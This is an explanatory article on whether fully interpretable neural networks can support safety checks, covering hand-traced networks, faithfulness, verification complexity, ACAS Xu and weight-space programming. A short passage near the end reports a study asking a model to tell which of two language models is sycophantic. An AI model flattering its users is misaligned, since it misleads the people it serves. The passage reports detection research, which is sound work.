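# Whether fully interpretable neural networks can support safety checks and high-stakes deployment

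## What it means to trace a network completely, and what a safety check asks

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a scan or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Developers rarely choose the numbers in those multiplications themselves. They write a training procedure that finds them from data. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers design this process but almost never understand the resulting mechanism. Interpretability is the field that tries to understand it. Part of the field works on fully interpretable networks, in which a person can state, follow and check every step from input to output. Most of these networks are tiny. Interest in them rests largely on the hope that someone who can read a network can also prove it safe,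 or find what is wrong with it, before it is used in a hospital or a car.

### The parts of a network

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, usually adds a constant, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The weights determine what the network computes. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. Bollig's lecture notes, *Verification of Neural Networks* (2026), define the standard "feed-forward" network as such a stack of layers.

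A recurrent network processes a sequence by applying the same weights at every step and carrying a short list of numbers, its hidden state, from one step to the next. Transformers, the design behind current language models, use attention. At each position in a text, the network computes how much to draw from other positions and mixes their information in those proportions.

Training starts with arbitrary weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error on example data, producing learned weights. Constructed weights are ones that a person or program writes to implement a known algorithm.

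### Two neurons, traced in full

*AlgZoo*, a collection of very small models that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published as test cases for interpretability, includes a network small enough to trace on paper. This network receives a number x0, then a number x1, and must identify the position of the second largest, which is the smaller of the two.

The network is recurrent and has two hidden neurons, here A and B, which both start at zero. Its input weights are (+1, −1), its recurrent matrix is [[−1, +1], [+1, −1]] and its output matrix is [[+1, −1], [−1, +1]]. That makes ten weights, with no added constants. Written out, with x for whichever number has just arrived:

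- new A = ReLU(x − A + B)
- new B = ReLU(−x + A − B)
- first output = A − B
- second output = B − A

If the first output is larger, the answer is x0; if the second is larger, the answer is x1.

For the pair (2, 1), A becomes ReLU(2) = 2 and B becomes ReLU(−2) = 0 after the first number. After the second, A becomes ReLU(1 − 2 + 0) = 0 and B becomes ReLU(−1 + 2 − 0) = 1. The outputs are −1 and +1, so the answer is x1, which is correct. For (1, 2), the state is (1, 0) after the first number and again after the second, since ReLU(2 − 1 + 0) = 1 and ReLU(−2 + 1 − 0) = 0. The outputs are +1 and −1, so the answer is x0, which is also correct.

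The same steps work with letters in place of numbers. After x0 arrives, A = ReLU(x0) and B = ReLU(−x0). At least one of the two is zero, and A − B equals x0 whatever its sign. This is why the network needs B at all: ReLU would wipe out a negative x0, and B keeps it. When x1 arrives, the sum inside A is x1 − (A − B), which is x1 − x0, and the sum inside B is x0 − x1. The final state is therefore A = ReLU(x1 − x0) and B = ReLU(x0 − x1), so B − A = x0 − x1. The second output minus the first is (B − A) − (A − B), or

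2(x0 − x1).

That difference is positive exactly when x0 is larger, which makes x1 the right answer, and negative exactly when x0 is the right answer. The network is correct for every pair of unequal real numbers.

Small size alone does not make this possible. Bollig compares two networks with three hidden neurons and the same layout. One has weights of +1, −1 and 0 and computes the larger of its two inputs by splitting a number into its positive and negative parts. The other has weights such as 0.33, −0.1 and 1.13. It gives 3.049 for (3, 2), 9.026 for (4, 9) and 92.79 for (4, 93). These results are close to the larger input, but Bollig says it is "less clear" what function the network computes.

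### Circuits, ablation, faithfulness and superposition

Nobody can do this algebra on a large network, so researchers look for circuits, which *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines as subgraphs of the network that implement specific functions. They usually test a proposed circuit by ablation, which means replacing some part of the network's activity with zero or an average and seeing what changes.

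Ablation can mislead even on the two-neuron network. With B held at zero, the outputs on (1, 2) are still +1 and −1, and A alone reproduces the full network's outputs exactly for any two positive numbers in rising order. On (2, 1), though, both outputs become 0, so the network no longer gives an answer. A researcher who had tried only rising positive pairs would have concluded that B does nothing. More generally, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, treats every mechanistic explanation as relative to a behaviour and to a distribution of examples.

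An explanation can also predict every output correctly and still be wrong about the mechanism. Suppose someone says the two-neuron network finds the larger number, then points to the other position. This predicts the correct answer for every unequal pair, but neither neuron is set up to find the larger number. After the second step, they hold the positive and negative parts of a difference. The explanation lacks faithfulness, the degree to which an account describes what the network really does rather than just matching its outputs. Anyone can check this in a network with ten weights. For large models, researchers rely on indirect measures, which are based on different assumptions and can disagree across tasks and models. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

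Another obstacle is superposition, in which a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. Each neuron then takes part in several concepts, so it has no single meaning. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrated this in small ReLU networks trained on artificial data with sparse features, meaning that each feature was absent most of the time.

### Four things that go by the name "fully interpretable"

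In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized papers for calling their models interpretable without defining the term. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still calls the concept ill-defined and sorts models by Lipton's categories. At least four properties are called full interpretability, and evidence about one may not apply to another.

Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person, given the input and the parameters, can go through every calculation in reasonable time. This depends more on the model's size than its type, so a compact neural network can be simulatable when a deep decision tree or an unwieldy list of rules is not. Bollig's unclear network easily meets this standard, since anyone with a pencil can work out that it outputs 3.049 for the input (3, 2), but they still won't know what the network computes in general.

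A model is decomposable, in Lipton's term, if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Designers can aim for this by, for example, making the neurons of one layer stand for concepts that people named in advance. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish "fully interpretable" models, whose full calculations people can understand, such as sparse decision trees, from models that people can understand only in part. A meaningful label doesn't guarantee a reliable explanation. In Lipton's example of a linear model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or infancy. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs verification like any other. Their example is attention,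 which some researchers considered inherently interpretable until later studies cast doubt on this.

A network can learn its weights through training and be reverse-engineered afterward. Sharkey and colleagues describe doing this in three steps, which are to break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them. The mechanism may be one that no person would have chosen. For example, a small transformer trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic) learned to use a Fourier transform. Researchers have to check whether their explanation is complete for each new network.

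**A network built from a known algorithm.** The two-neuron network belongs here, because its weights are constructed. The approach is not confined to toys. Mehta, Singh and Xu (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had a language-model agent write a network's weights and features directly in code, without gradient-based training, and revise them after each trial. In the visual cortex the resulting models predicted brain activity better than existing interpretable ones. (Lipton's "algorithmic transparency" sounds like the same thing but concerns the learning procedure, for example a proof that training always reaches the same solution.)

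Post-hoc explanation uses a separate method to account for an opaque model's output after the fact. The explanation might be a heat map over the input, or text from a generator trained on explanations people wrote. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such a generator aims at plausibility, meaning how convincing an explanation is to people, and that its explanations are not guaranteed to be faithful. They imagine a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, and suggest that this may be the worst case. Rudin (2018) argues against explaining opaque models this way in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. Reverse engineers also work after training, but they make claims about the network's own weights and activity, which an ablation can refute.

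### Testing, inspection and proof

The traces of (2, 1) and (1, 2) were tests, and a test checks only one of the permitted inputs. For this reason, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) consider testing insufficient where errors are intolerable, in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*. Testing can easily miss rare errors. ARC's trained network of the same shape errs on about 1 pair in 13,000, so testing 1,000 random pairs would find no errors more than nine times in ten.

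Inspection means reading the weights and judging what they do. It can expose a fault that the chosen tests miss. If the +1 connection from B to A were missing, the network would still be right on every unequal pair of positive numbers. On (−5, −3) it would return 0 and 0, because A would no longer receive the negative number that B holds. A tester who used only positive numbers would never notice the fault, though drawing numbers of both signs would soon reveal it. Someone reading the weights would see the gap immediately if they understood what B was for, but an inspector can overlook negative numbers just as the tester did.

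Formal verification proves that a network meets a specification for every input in a stated set. For a network f, a set of inputs X and a required property ψ, the claim is that ψ(f(x)) holds for all x in X. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain that in practice, verification programs search for a counterexample, which is an input in X that violates the property. If they show that none exists, the property is proved. If they find one, they return it, as they would (−5, −3) for the damaged network. Some faster methods may also return "unknown". The proof covers the network as a mathematical object. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) established that it does not automatically extend to the deployed program, which computes with rounded numbers.

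The algebra above showed that the outputs differ by 2(x0 − x1). This proves the network correct only relative to a specification, in this case that the larger output marks the smaller number for every pair of unequal real numbers. If the specification instead required the larger output to mark the larger number, the same ten weights would be wrong on every such pair. If it also covered equal numbers, someone would have to decide what a tie should produce.

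The most widely studied specification is local robustness, which requires that the answer stay the same when the input changes slightly. At (2, 1), the two-neuron network keeps its answer as long as each number moves by less than 0.5. At (2, 1.9), shifting each number by 0.1 can reverse the answer, which is correct because the order of the numbers reverses too. A specification that required the same answer after that shift would be badly chosen, because a network that is right on every input would fail it.

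For most uses that matter, nobody can fully specify the correct output. Bollig observes that nobody can write down precisely which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need the network. Tracing the network completely would not supply that definition. People can specify narrower properties, such as robustness, or a fairness condition under which a loan decision must not change when only the applicant's gender or ethnicity does.

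### When the stakes are high

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, call a setting high-stakes if a single failure could be catastrophic. In such a setting, good average performance is not enough, and very low failure rates are hard to measure. Their mild stand-in for catastrophe was a filter's failure to block a story continuation in which a character is injured. After the last round of adversarial training, the filter, at a strict threshold, missed 2 of 2,447 injurious passages in an ordinary test. Contractors with a search tool still needed only 26 minutes on average to find an injurious passage that it missed.

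Governments tend to define stakes by the effect on people. A 2025 memorandum from the US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to federal agencies classed AI as "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety, with or without human oversight. A wrongly rejected job application can meet this definition without being a catastrophe in Ziegler's sense. The Office of Personnel Management's *Use of artificial intelligence in the federal hiring process* says the output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data and evaluates the logic of the decision before adopting the result. An official can hardly evaluate that logic if nobody can state it. Rudin and colleagues think interpretability is probably unnecessary for low-stakes uses such as advertising, or where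 a person can check the result afterwards, as with software that outlines the chambers of the heart.

Whether transparency helps in a high-stakes setting comes down to three questions:

1. Can a person read the network completely? For the two-neuron network the answer is yes, and the reading takes half a page.
2. Does the reading yield a guarantee, or expose a fault? Here it gave a proof, but only once there was a specification to prove.
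3. Does that improve the decision to deploy? Rudin and colleagues are careful on this point: an interpretable model lets people decide whether to trust it, and they may well decide against. Whether people who can see inside a model actually decide better is a matter for experiment.

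## What complexity theory and verification tools show about transparent and opaque networks

Half a page of algebra was enough to prove the two-neuron network correct. For networks with hundreds or millions of neurons, we need to know how much work a proof takes and whether being able to understand the network reduces that work. Complexity theory, which studies how the work of solving a problem grows with its size, gives discouraging worst-case results. Verification programs often need much less work than the worst case, including on networks that nobody has interpreted.

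### Why the cases multiply

To prove that ψ(f(x)) holds for every permitted input x, a program has to rule out every counterexample. This is hard because each ReLU neuron can be either on, passing its number through unchanged, or off, returning zero. For any fixed on/off pattern, the network reduces to a linear function, a sum of inputs times constants, which standard methods can check quickly. But the number of patterns doubles with each added neuron. Ten neurons have 1,024 patterns, and the number for 300 neurons has 91 digits.

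In *When to Trust AI*, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) work through a network with two inputs and two layers of two ReLUs each. Going backwards from the output, they get four pieces from the second layer's on/off patterns, and the first layer divides these into 16.

Many on/off patterns never occur. In the two-neuron network, A and B always receive opposite numbers, so they are never on together. A program might save time by skipping such patterns, but verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. No known method for NP-hard problems avoids exponential growth in the worst case, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

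The reason is that a small network can encode a logic puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle has variables that are each 0 (false) or 1 (true) and a list of clauses such as "a or not-b or c", and the task is to find values that satisfy every clause. One neuron can check each clause. For this example, ReLU(b − a − c) is 1 if a = 0, b = 1 and c = 0, the only combination that breaks the clause, and 0 for every other combination. The network's first output is 1 minus the sum of these neurons, so it reaches 1 only if no clause is broken. Two more neurons per variable, combined as ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1), give 0 when a is 0 or 1 and a positive number in between. The second output is the sum of these values over all variables. The puzzle then has a solution exactly when some input makes the first output at least 1 and the second at most 0. Anyone who could quickly prove that no such input exists could therefore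 quickly prove that a puzzle has no solution.

This network is about as transparent as a network can be, with a single hidden layer, constructed weights and a stated job for each neuron. Yet proving things about it is as hard as solving the puzzle it encodes, so knowing what every neuron does doesn't guarantee an easy proof. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 such networks, built from random puzzles with known answers. The competition uses them to catch verification programs that give wrong answers.

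### Which questions are easier for simpler models

NP-hardness describes the worst case for a whole class of models, so it can be used to compare classes. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet, Pérez and Subercaseaux, 2020) makes such a comparison. One of its questions is which features, or input values, are enough to determine a single decision. A set of features is a sufficient explanation if no change to the other features can alter the decision.

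Checking whether a proposed set of fixed features guarantees a prediction is easy for a decision tree, because one can follow every branch that those features leave open and see whether all the leaves agree. It is also easy for a linear model, where one can set each free feature to the value that counts most against the prediction. For a multilayer network, the check is a verification problem, so it is NP-hard.

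The difficulty of finding the smallest sufficient set of features depends on the type of model. For a linear model with yes/no inputs, a program can sort the features by how far each could push the output toward a different decision, then hold their values fixed in that order, starting with the largest. For general networks, the problem belongs to a complexity class that theorists believe lies above NP, and in the worst case a program needs exponentially many verification queries, each of them NP-hard. Barceló and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even for decision trees, which have a reputation for being easy to interpret.

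The ranking can also change with the question. Bassan, Amir and Katz showed in 2024 that for linear models, it is harder to find features that suffice across all inputs than features that suffice for one decision. For decision trees and neural networks, they found the reverse. Results like these therefore do not place models on a single scale of interpretability.

### Networks that add up separate parts

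Neural additive models are a kind of network built to be easier to read. Each input goes to its own small subnetwork, and the model adds up the results:

f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A person can plot each subnetwork of a neural additive model as a curve. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, found that this structure also greatly reduces the computation needed to find the smallest sufficient explanation. This is the smallest set of features that, when held fixed, guarantees the prediction while the other features vary by a limited amount.

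An invented loan decision shows why. The model gives an applicant a score of 5 and approves any score of 0 or more. Changes to the five features can lower the score by at most 4, 3, 2, 1 and 1. Because the subnetworks do not interact, these losses add up. If the first two features stay fixed, the other three can lower the score by at most 4, so the approval stands. Fixing any one feature is not enough, so the smallest explanation has two features.

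The usual method for general networks starts with every feature fixed and frees them one at a time where possible. In the order given, it frees the first feature, keeps the second and third fixed because the losses would reach 7 and 6, frees the fourth, and keeps the fifth fixed. None of the three features still fixed can now be freed, but the set is larger than necessary.

Bassan and colleagues' algorithm avoids this in two stages:

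1. For each subnetwork, a verifier brackets the largest possible loss between two numbers and narrows the gap until the features can be put in order. The subnetworks are small, and the program can work on all of them in parallel.
2. The program then searches along that order, halving the range each time, for the smallest number of features that have to stay fixed.

With 32 features, the second stage takes about five queries to the full network, while trying every subset would take more than four billion. The first stage can be slower if two features nearly tie, but the number of queries still grows only in proportion to the size of the model.

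Bassan and colleagues compared the algorithm with the one-at-a-time method on three standard datasets. The table gives the average number of features per explanation and the average time to find one.

| Dataset | New algorithm | One at a time, fixed order | One at a time, ordered by sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 features, 36 s | 16.6 features, 635 s | 16.3 features, 637 s |
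| CREDIT | 3.8 features, 133 s | 12.4 features, 474 s | 3.8 features, 408 s |
| FICO HELOC (home loans) | 5.6 features, 318 s | 15.6 features, 146 s | 9.5 features, 250 s |

On the home-loan data, the new algorithm was the slowest of the three, though it produced much shorter explanations. All three methods ran on the same additive models, so the table shows how much a program gains by exploiting their structure, but not how much easier these models are to verify than ordinary networks trained for the same task.

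People usually interpret an additive model by computing each curve at sample points and looking at the plot. In another experiment, Bassan and colleagues replaced every verification query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples. This cut the time to between five and seven seconds, but a verifier could confirm only 31% of the resulting explanations on CREDIT and 25% on the home-loan data. Sampling can miss a dip between two points, so reading even a transparent model this way can give explanations that do not hold.

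### When inputs interact

Additive models cannot represent interactions between inputs, such as a high income mattering only if the applicant has little debt. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) studied models whose parts can each take several inputs. They proved that finding the smallest sufficient explanation is as hard for these models as for general networks, even if each part is limited to a fixed number of inputs.

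In their example, a model has one part that depends on features 1 and 2 and another that depends on features 2 and 3. Features 1 and 3 stay fixed. If feature 2 is 0, the parts contribute −2 and +3; if it is 1, they contribute +3 and −2. The total is +1 either way, so the decision does not change. A program that added up the worst case for each part would get −4 and report that the decision could change. That total is impossible because feature 2 cannot be 0 in one part and 1 in the other. To avoid this error, a program has to track such dependences, potentially through exponentially many combinations.

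Refaeli and colleagues found two ways around the problem. One is to accept the pessimistic sum as a stricter test. Any explanation that passes is still sufficient, but a smaller one may exist. The other is to keep the interactions sparse, so that the features fall into small, unconnected groups. These groups behave like the subnetworks of an additive model, and the algorithm again finds the true minimum in a number of query rounds that grows linearly with the model's size.

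With parts that took at most two inputs, the sparse version found smaller explanations on average than both one-at-a-time methods on all nine datasets tested, and it was the fastest on seven. On home loans, it needed 21% of the features and took about 12 minutes, while the other methods needed 55% and 62% and took about 50 minutes. Allowing parts with four inputs on a bike-rental dataset often made the search much harder to finish. These proofs take little computation because of the limit on which inputs can affect one another, and each relaxation of that limit adds computation.

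A small sufficient explanation can expose a fault, such as a loan decision that rests entirely on a feature that should not count, but it cannot show that the decision is right.

### Proofs about networks nobody has read

Verification programs need no account of what a neuron means. The usual starting point is bound propagation, which pushes ranges of numbers through the network. Kwiatkowska and Zhang's example has inputs x1 and x2 between −1 and 1, and the following neurons and outputs:

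- z1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) and z2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- z3 = ReLU(z1 + 3z2) and z4 = ReLU(−z1 + 2z2)
- y1 = z3 and y2 = −2z3 − z4

The property to prove is that y1 is never less than y2. In its simplest form, the method goes like this:

1. The sums x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 both lie between −2 and 2, so z1 and z2 lie between 0 and 2.
2. z3 is therefore at most 2 + 3 × 2 = 8, and z4 is at most 2 × 2 = 4. Neither can be negative.
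3. y1 lies between 0 and 8, and y2 lies between −20 and 0. The property holds.

The 8 is an overestimate, because no input makes z1 and z2 both equal to 2. The real maximum of z3 is 6. Better programs track how each neuron depends on the inputs by replacing the bent ReLU with straight lines above and below it. For a sum s between −2 and 2, ReLU(s) is at most 1 + s/2. Substituting this bound into z1 + 3z2 gives an upper bound of 4 + 2x1 − x2, which is at most 7.

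Now suppose we want to prove that y1 never exceeds 6.5. This is true, but a bound of 7 can't prove it, so a verification program can use branch-and-bound. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) describes this as a loop over a list of unresolved cases. For each case, the program first looks for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes a bound. If the bound doesn't prove the property, the program picks a neuron and replaces the case with two, one where the neuron is on and one where it is off. The proof is complete when the list is empty.

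Splitting on z1 settles the example with two cases instead of 16. When z1 is on, it equals exactly x1 + x2, and when it is off, it equals 0. The bound on z3 falls to 6 in both cases. Splitting on z2 first would have left a bound of 7 in the case where z2 is on, so the program would have had to keep splitting. Much of the engineering in these tools goes into choosing which neuron to split. Reluplex, an early verifier that Katz and colleagues introduced in 2017, splits a neuron only after repeated attempts to repair an inconsistent solution have failed.

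A person reading the weights could have proved the original property faster. Since z3 and z4 cannot be negative, y1 is never below zero and y2 is never above zero for any inputs, not just those between −1 and 1. A good explanation can shorten a proof in this way, as a later section shows for trained networks, but the program proved the property without one.

### Aircraft collision avoidance

The best-known test of these methods is ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks that advise an aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs describing the two aircraft, 300 ReLU neurons in six layers, and five outputs that score the possible advisories. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. One property that Katz and colleagues wrote for Reluplex requires, roughly, that the network not choose "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching.

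Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 questions. In the original work, some checks took seconds, others took days, and some never finished. At the 2026 competition, three programs answered all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds each. They proved that the property holds in 139 cases and refuted it in 47, each time by producing a specific encounter in which the network breaks the property.

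An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which have far too many on/off patterns to check one by one, and the proofs do not depend on knowing what any neuron represents. ACAS Xu therefore shows that people can prove useful things about a trained network, and find its faults, without understanding how it works. However, the networks are small, and their five inputs leave relatively little space to search.

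### How far the tools reach

The 2026 competition included networks with from about 100 parameters to 138 million. In its main track, the winning program, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. A deliberately simple program that looked for counterexamples and then propagated bounds, without splitting, settled 1,551. Vibecheck, which Wehbe and Bak built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second.

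The 94% is a poor guide to how any particular network would fare, because the organisers and entrants choose the questions. On image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, α,β-CROWN settled 160 of 200 questions. It settled 38 of 60 in a set drawn partly from cases on which it had already timed out. Parameter counts can also mislead, because some of the questions about the network with 138 million parameters, which classifies photographs, concern changes to a single pixel. The contributors of the vision transformer test cut the networks down to two or three layers to make them tractable, which left them about 60% accurate on a standard set of small images. They asked only whether the answer could change if each colour value moved by 1/255 of its range.

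De Palma and colleagues worked with image networks of about 230,000 ReLUs, where many verification queries time out. A conventional verified explanation counts a pixel as important whenever the verifier cannot prove otherwise, so timeouts can make the explanation cover much of the image. Their method separates pixels that provably do not matter, pixels for which it found a change that alters the answer, and pixels it could not decide. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) instead merged neurons that behave alike over the inputs in question. They built the smaller network so that any explanation proved sufficient for it is also sufficient for the original. The merging is mechanical and does not require anyone to interpret the neurons.

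Verification programs make mistakes. Ladner and colleagues list eight that gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. The competition's winner did so once and the fourth-placed program 94 times. Rounding in the deployed network is another source of error. For now, users have to take a "verified" result partly on trust, but the organisers hope eventually to require a written proof, which other software could check, for each property a program reports as proved.

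### Structure that helps, with or without understanding

One of the competition's tests shows that how hard a network is to verify depends on more than what it computes. A program called Relusplitter rewrites a network to make it harder to verify without changing its outputs. It does this by making "stable" neurons unstable. Stable neurons are always on or always off for every permitted input, so they never force the verifier to split the problem into cases.

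Developers can also train networks to be easier to verify, for example by penalizing loose bounds, but these networks may be no easier for a person to read. Verifying them can still be slow. On one network trained this way, the verifier α,β-CROWN timed out on 14% of 10,000 verification queries, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each.

Additive models are both readable and easier to verify because their parts are separate, so a person can plot each curve and a program can bound each part alone. The 3-SAT networks are readable but hard to verify, and verification tools often work on many of the image classifiers even though people can't read them. Someone who wants a proof should therefore ask for stable neurons, separate parts or tight bounds, which a readable design may not provide.

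### Controllers that run without a time limit

The ACAS Xu properties concern one advisory at a time. They don't cover what happens after the aircraft has turned and the network gives further advisories. Some tools simulate this loop from every possible starting state, but only for a fixed period, often seconds. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer present VerSAILLE, a method that gives proofs that hold for any length of time.

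The method starts from a control envelope, a rule that specifies which actions are allowed in each situation. Engineers first prove, without reference to any neural network, that a system will remain safe forever if it stays within the envelope. Their proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and that every allowed action preserves.

For example, a car might be closing a gap g on the car ahead at relative speed v. If it can brake at rate B, it needs a distance of v²/2B to stop closing the gap, so a simple invariant is that v²/2B is less than g. An action is allowed if it keeps this true until the controller next acts. Within those limits, the network may brake gently for comfort or save fuel.

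VerSAILLE reduces this to checking the network alone, to see whether it chooses an allowed action in every situation that satisfies the invariant. If a verifier proves that it does, the system stays safe at every step for as long as it runs. The condition contains a squared term, which most verifiers cannot handle, so Teuber and colleagues approximate that term with straight-line pieces and check any apparent counterexample against the exact condition.

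Teuber and colleagues applied the method to networks that give vertical collision-avoidance advice, each with six layers of 45 ReLUs. They divided the problem into eight cases according to the previous advisory and assumed that the intruder flies level. Two cases were safe under that assumption, but for each of the other six the program listed between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of unsafe inputs. In one unsafe encounter, the network tells the pilot to climb and then to descend. Six seconds after the reversal, the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally or 100 feet vertically, which the paper defines as a near mid-air collision. When the researchers let the intruder climb or descend, they found counterexamples in the two safe cases as well.

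They also trained a controller to steer an airship in wind. The controller performed very well on average, but the analysis showed that rare gusts made it unsafe across large parts of its input space.

This kind of verification is limited to small networks, and the largest verified in that study had 270 ReLUs. Tools that check small changes to a single image can handle networks with hundreds of thousands, but they cover a tiny fraction of possible inputs, and a controller has to be safe in every situation it can reach.

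### Where the property comes from

The envelope for the collision-avoidance networks came from earlier work by Jeannin and colleagues on how aircraft move and when they can still avoid each other. Studying the networks' weights would not have produced it. A perfectly readable network that gave the same advice would have needed the same envelope and failed in the same six cases.

Even the standard question of robustness involves a choice of this kind. *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a network that reads traffic signs. The network would most easily misread a particular stop sign as "no passing", and most formal methods would concentrate on that mistake. Misreading the sign as a 60 km/h speed limit is less likely but far more dangerous. The paper's method can prove that changing a chosen set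 of pixels by a given amount will not cause the dangerous mistake, but the user first has to specify that mistake.

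## Networks built from a known algorithm

A control envelope, such as the rule for braking behind another car, is already most of an algorithm. Someone who has the whole algorithm can skip training and write it into a network's weights, as with the two-neuron network that picks out the smaller number. People have done this by hand and with compilers, and since November 2026 language models have done it too. These networks are the easiest to read completely, so they are useful for studying what a complete reading contributes to a safety check.

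### From a rule to weights

Take the rule "if f₁ is at least 3 and f₂ is at least 2, choose action a", where both inputs are whole numbers. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, gives a recipe for writing such rules in ReLUs. Two neurons make a switch for any threshold c:

ReLU(f − c + 1) − ReLU(f − c)

With c = 3, this gives 2 − 1 = 1 when f is 4, 1 − 0 = 1 when f is 3, and 0 when f is 2 or less. The rule needs two switches, s₁ and s₂, which together use four neurons. A fifth neuron, ReLU(s₁ + s₂ − 1), equals 1 only when both switches are on. A large weight from that neuron to the output for action a makes the network choose that action.

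The translation is exact only for whole numbers. If f₁ were 2.5, the first switch would be at 0.5, and the network would behave in a way the rule doesn't specify.

### Compilers for transformers

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav introduced a small programming language called RASP in *Thinking Like Transformers* (2021). Its operations match what a transformer can do, which is to compute something at each position separately, or to select some positions and average a value over them. This program finds what fraction of the letters so far are "x":

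1. At each position, set is_x to 1 if the letter is x and to 0 otherwise.
2. For each position, select that position and all earlier ones.
3. Average is_x over the selected positions.

On "xax", is_x is 1, 0, 1, and the program returns 1, 1/2 and 2/3.

Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, compiles RASP programs into transformer weights. In the compiled network, each position has a list of numbers with separate slots for the letter, the position and each intermediate result. A layer of ordinary neurons reads the letter and writes is_x into its own slot. An attention head then does steps 2 and 3. Suppose its weights give a score of 50 to every position up to the current one and 0 to later ones. Attention exponentiates these scores and scales them into proportions that sum to 1. At the third letter, all three scores are equal, so each letter gets a proportion of 1/3 and the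 head writes (1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 2/3 into the output slot. At the second letter, the third letter gets a proportion of about 10⁻²², so the answer is 1/2 with a negligible error.

Lindner and colleagues intended Tracr for testing interpretability tools. Researchers can apply a tool to a compiled network and check whether it recovers the mechanism they put there. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen instead trained a transformer under restrictions, such as having each attention head look at only one position, so that they could convert the trained network into a readable Python program. Because the program is learned in training, someone still has to read it to find out whether it is the right one.

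### Language models that write weights

Tracr needs a formal program as its input. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) instead described a task in ordinary language to GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, which wrote the weights itself. They also had Astra read and edit existing networks without training, and called the whole approach weight-space programming.

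*Weight-Space Programming* (Maier, 2026) sorts its eight experiments by strength. The results for writing and editing networks rest on many trials. In a version of the video game Breakout, Astra's network averaged 517.4 points over 1,000 episodes, against 25.3 for a network that the researchers had trained by trial and error for 500 million steps. In another game, Seaquest, Astra's network reached only about 60% of the trained network's score. Astra also edited a controller that had failed in 256 attempts to get a car over a ramp. After Astra changed 3.5% of its weights, the controller succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes.

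The evidence on reading networks is weaker. Astra correctly identified the game for all four networks, but the researchers had labelled the inputs by role (agent, obstacle, reward), which reveals a lot about the game. The experiment closest to a safety check asked which of two language models was sycophantic, or inclined to flatter its users. Astra failed all four attempts when it could see only the weights. When it could also see the models' attention patterns, it was right all three times, which would happen one time in eight by guessing.

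Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, tested whether Astra could read clinical networks trained on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. They planted a relationship in the data, such as a risk that rises once a laboratory value passes a threshold, and asked Astra to find it. With the weights in the prompt and no tools, Astra succeeded in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights. At 3,457 weights, it found an interaction between two laboratory values in only one of three runs. With a calculator, it succeeded in all 39 runs, which included networks of up to 38,401 weights. It did equally well when the calculator hid the weights and returned only the network's predictions, so for these networks, seeing the weights added nothing to being able to run many experiments.

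Networks written from a known algorithm tend to be readable. Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, rebuilt 21 language-task models that Singh and colleagues had written in the same way and found that 99% of their parameters were exactly zero. 95% of the rest were small integers or powers of two.

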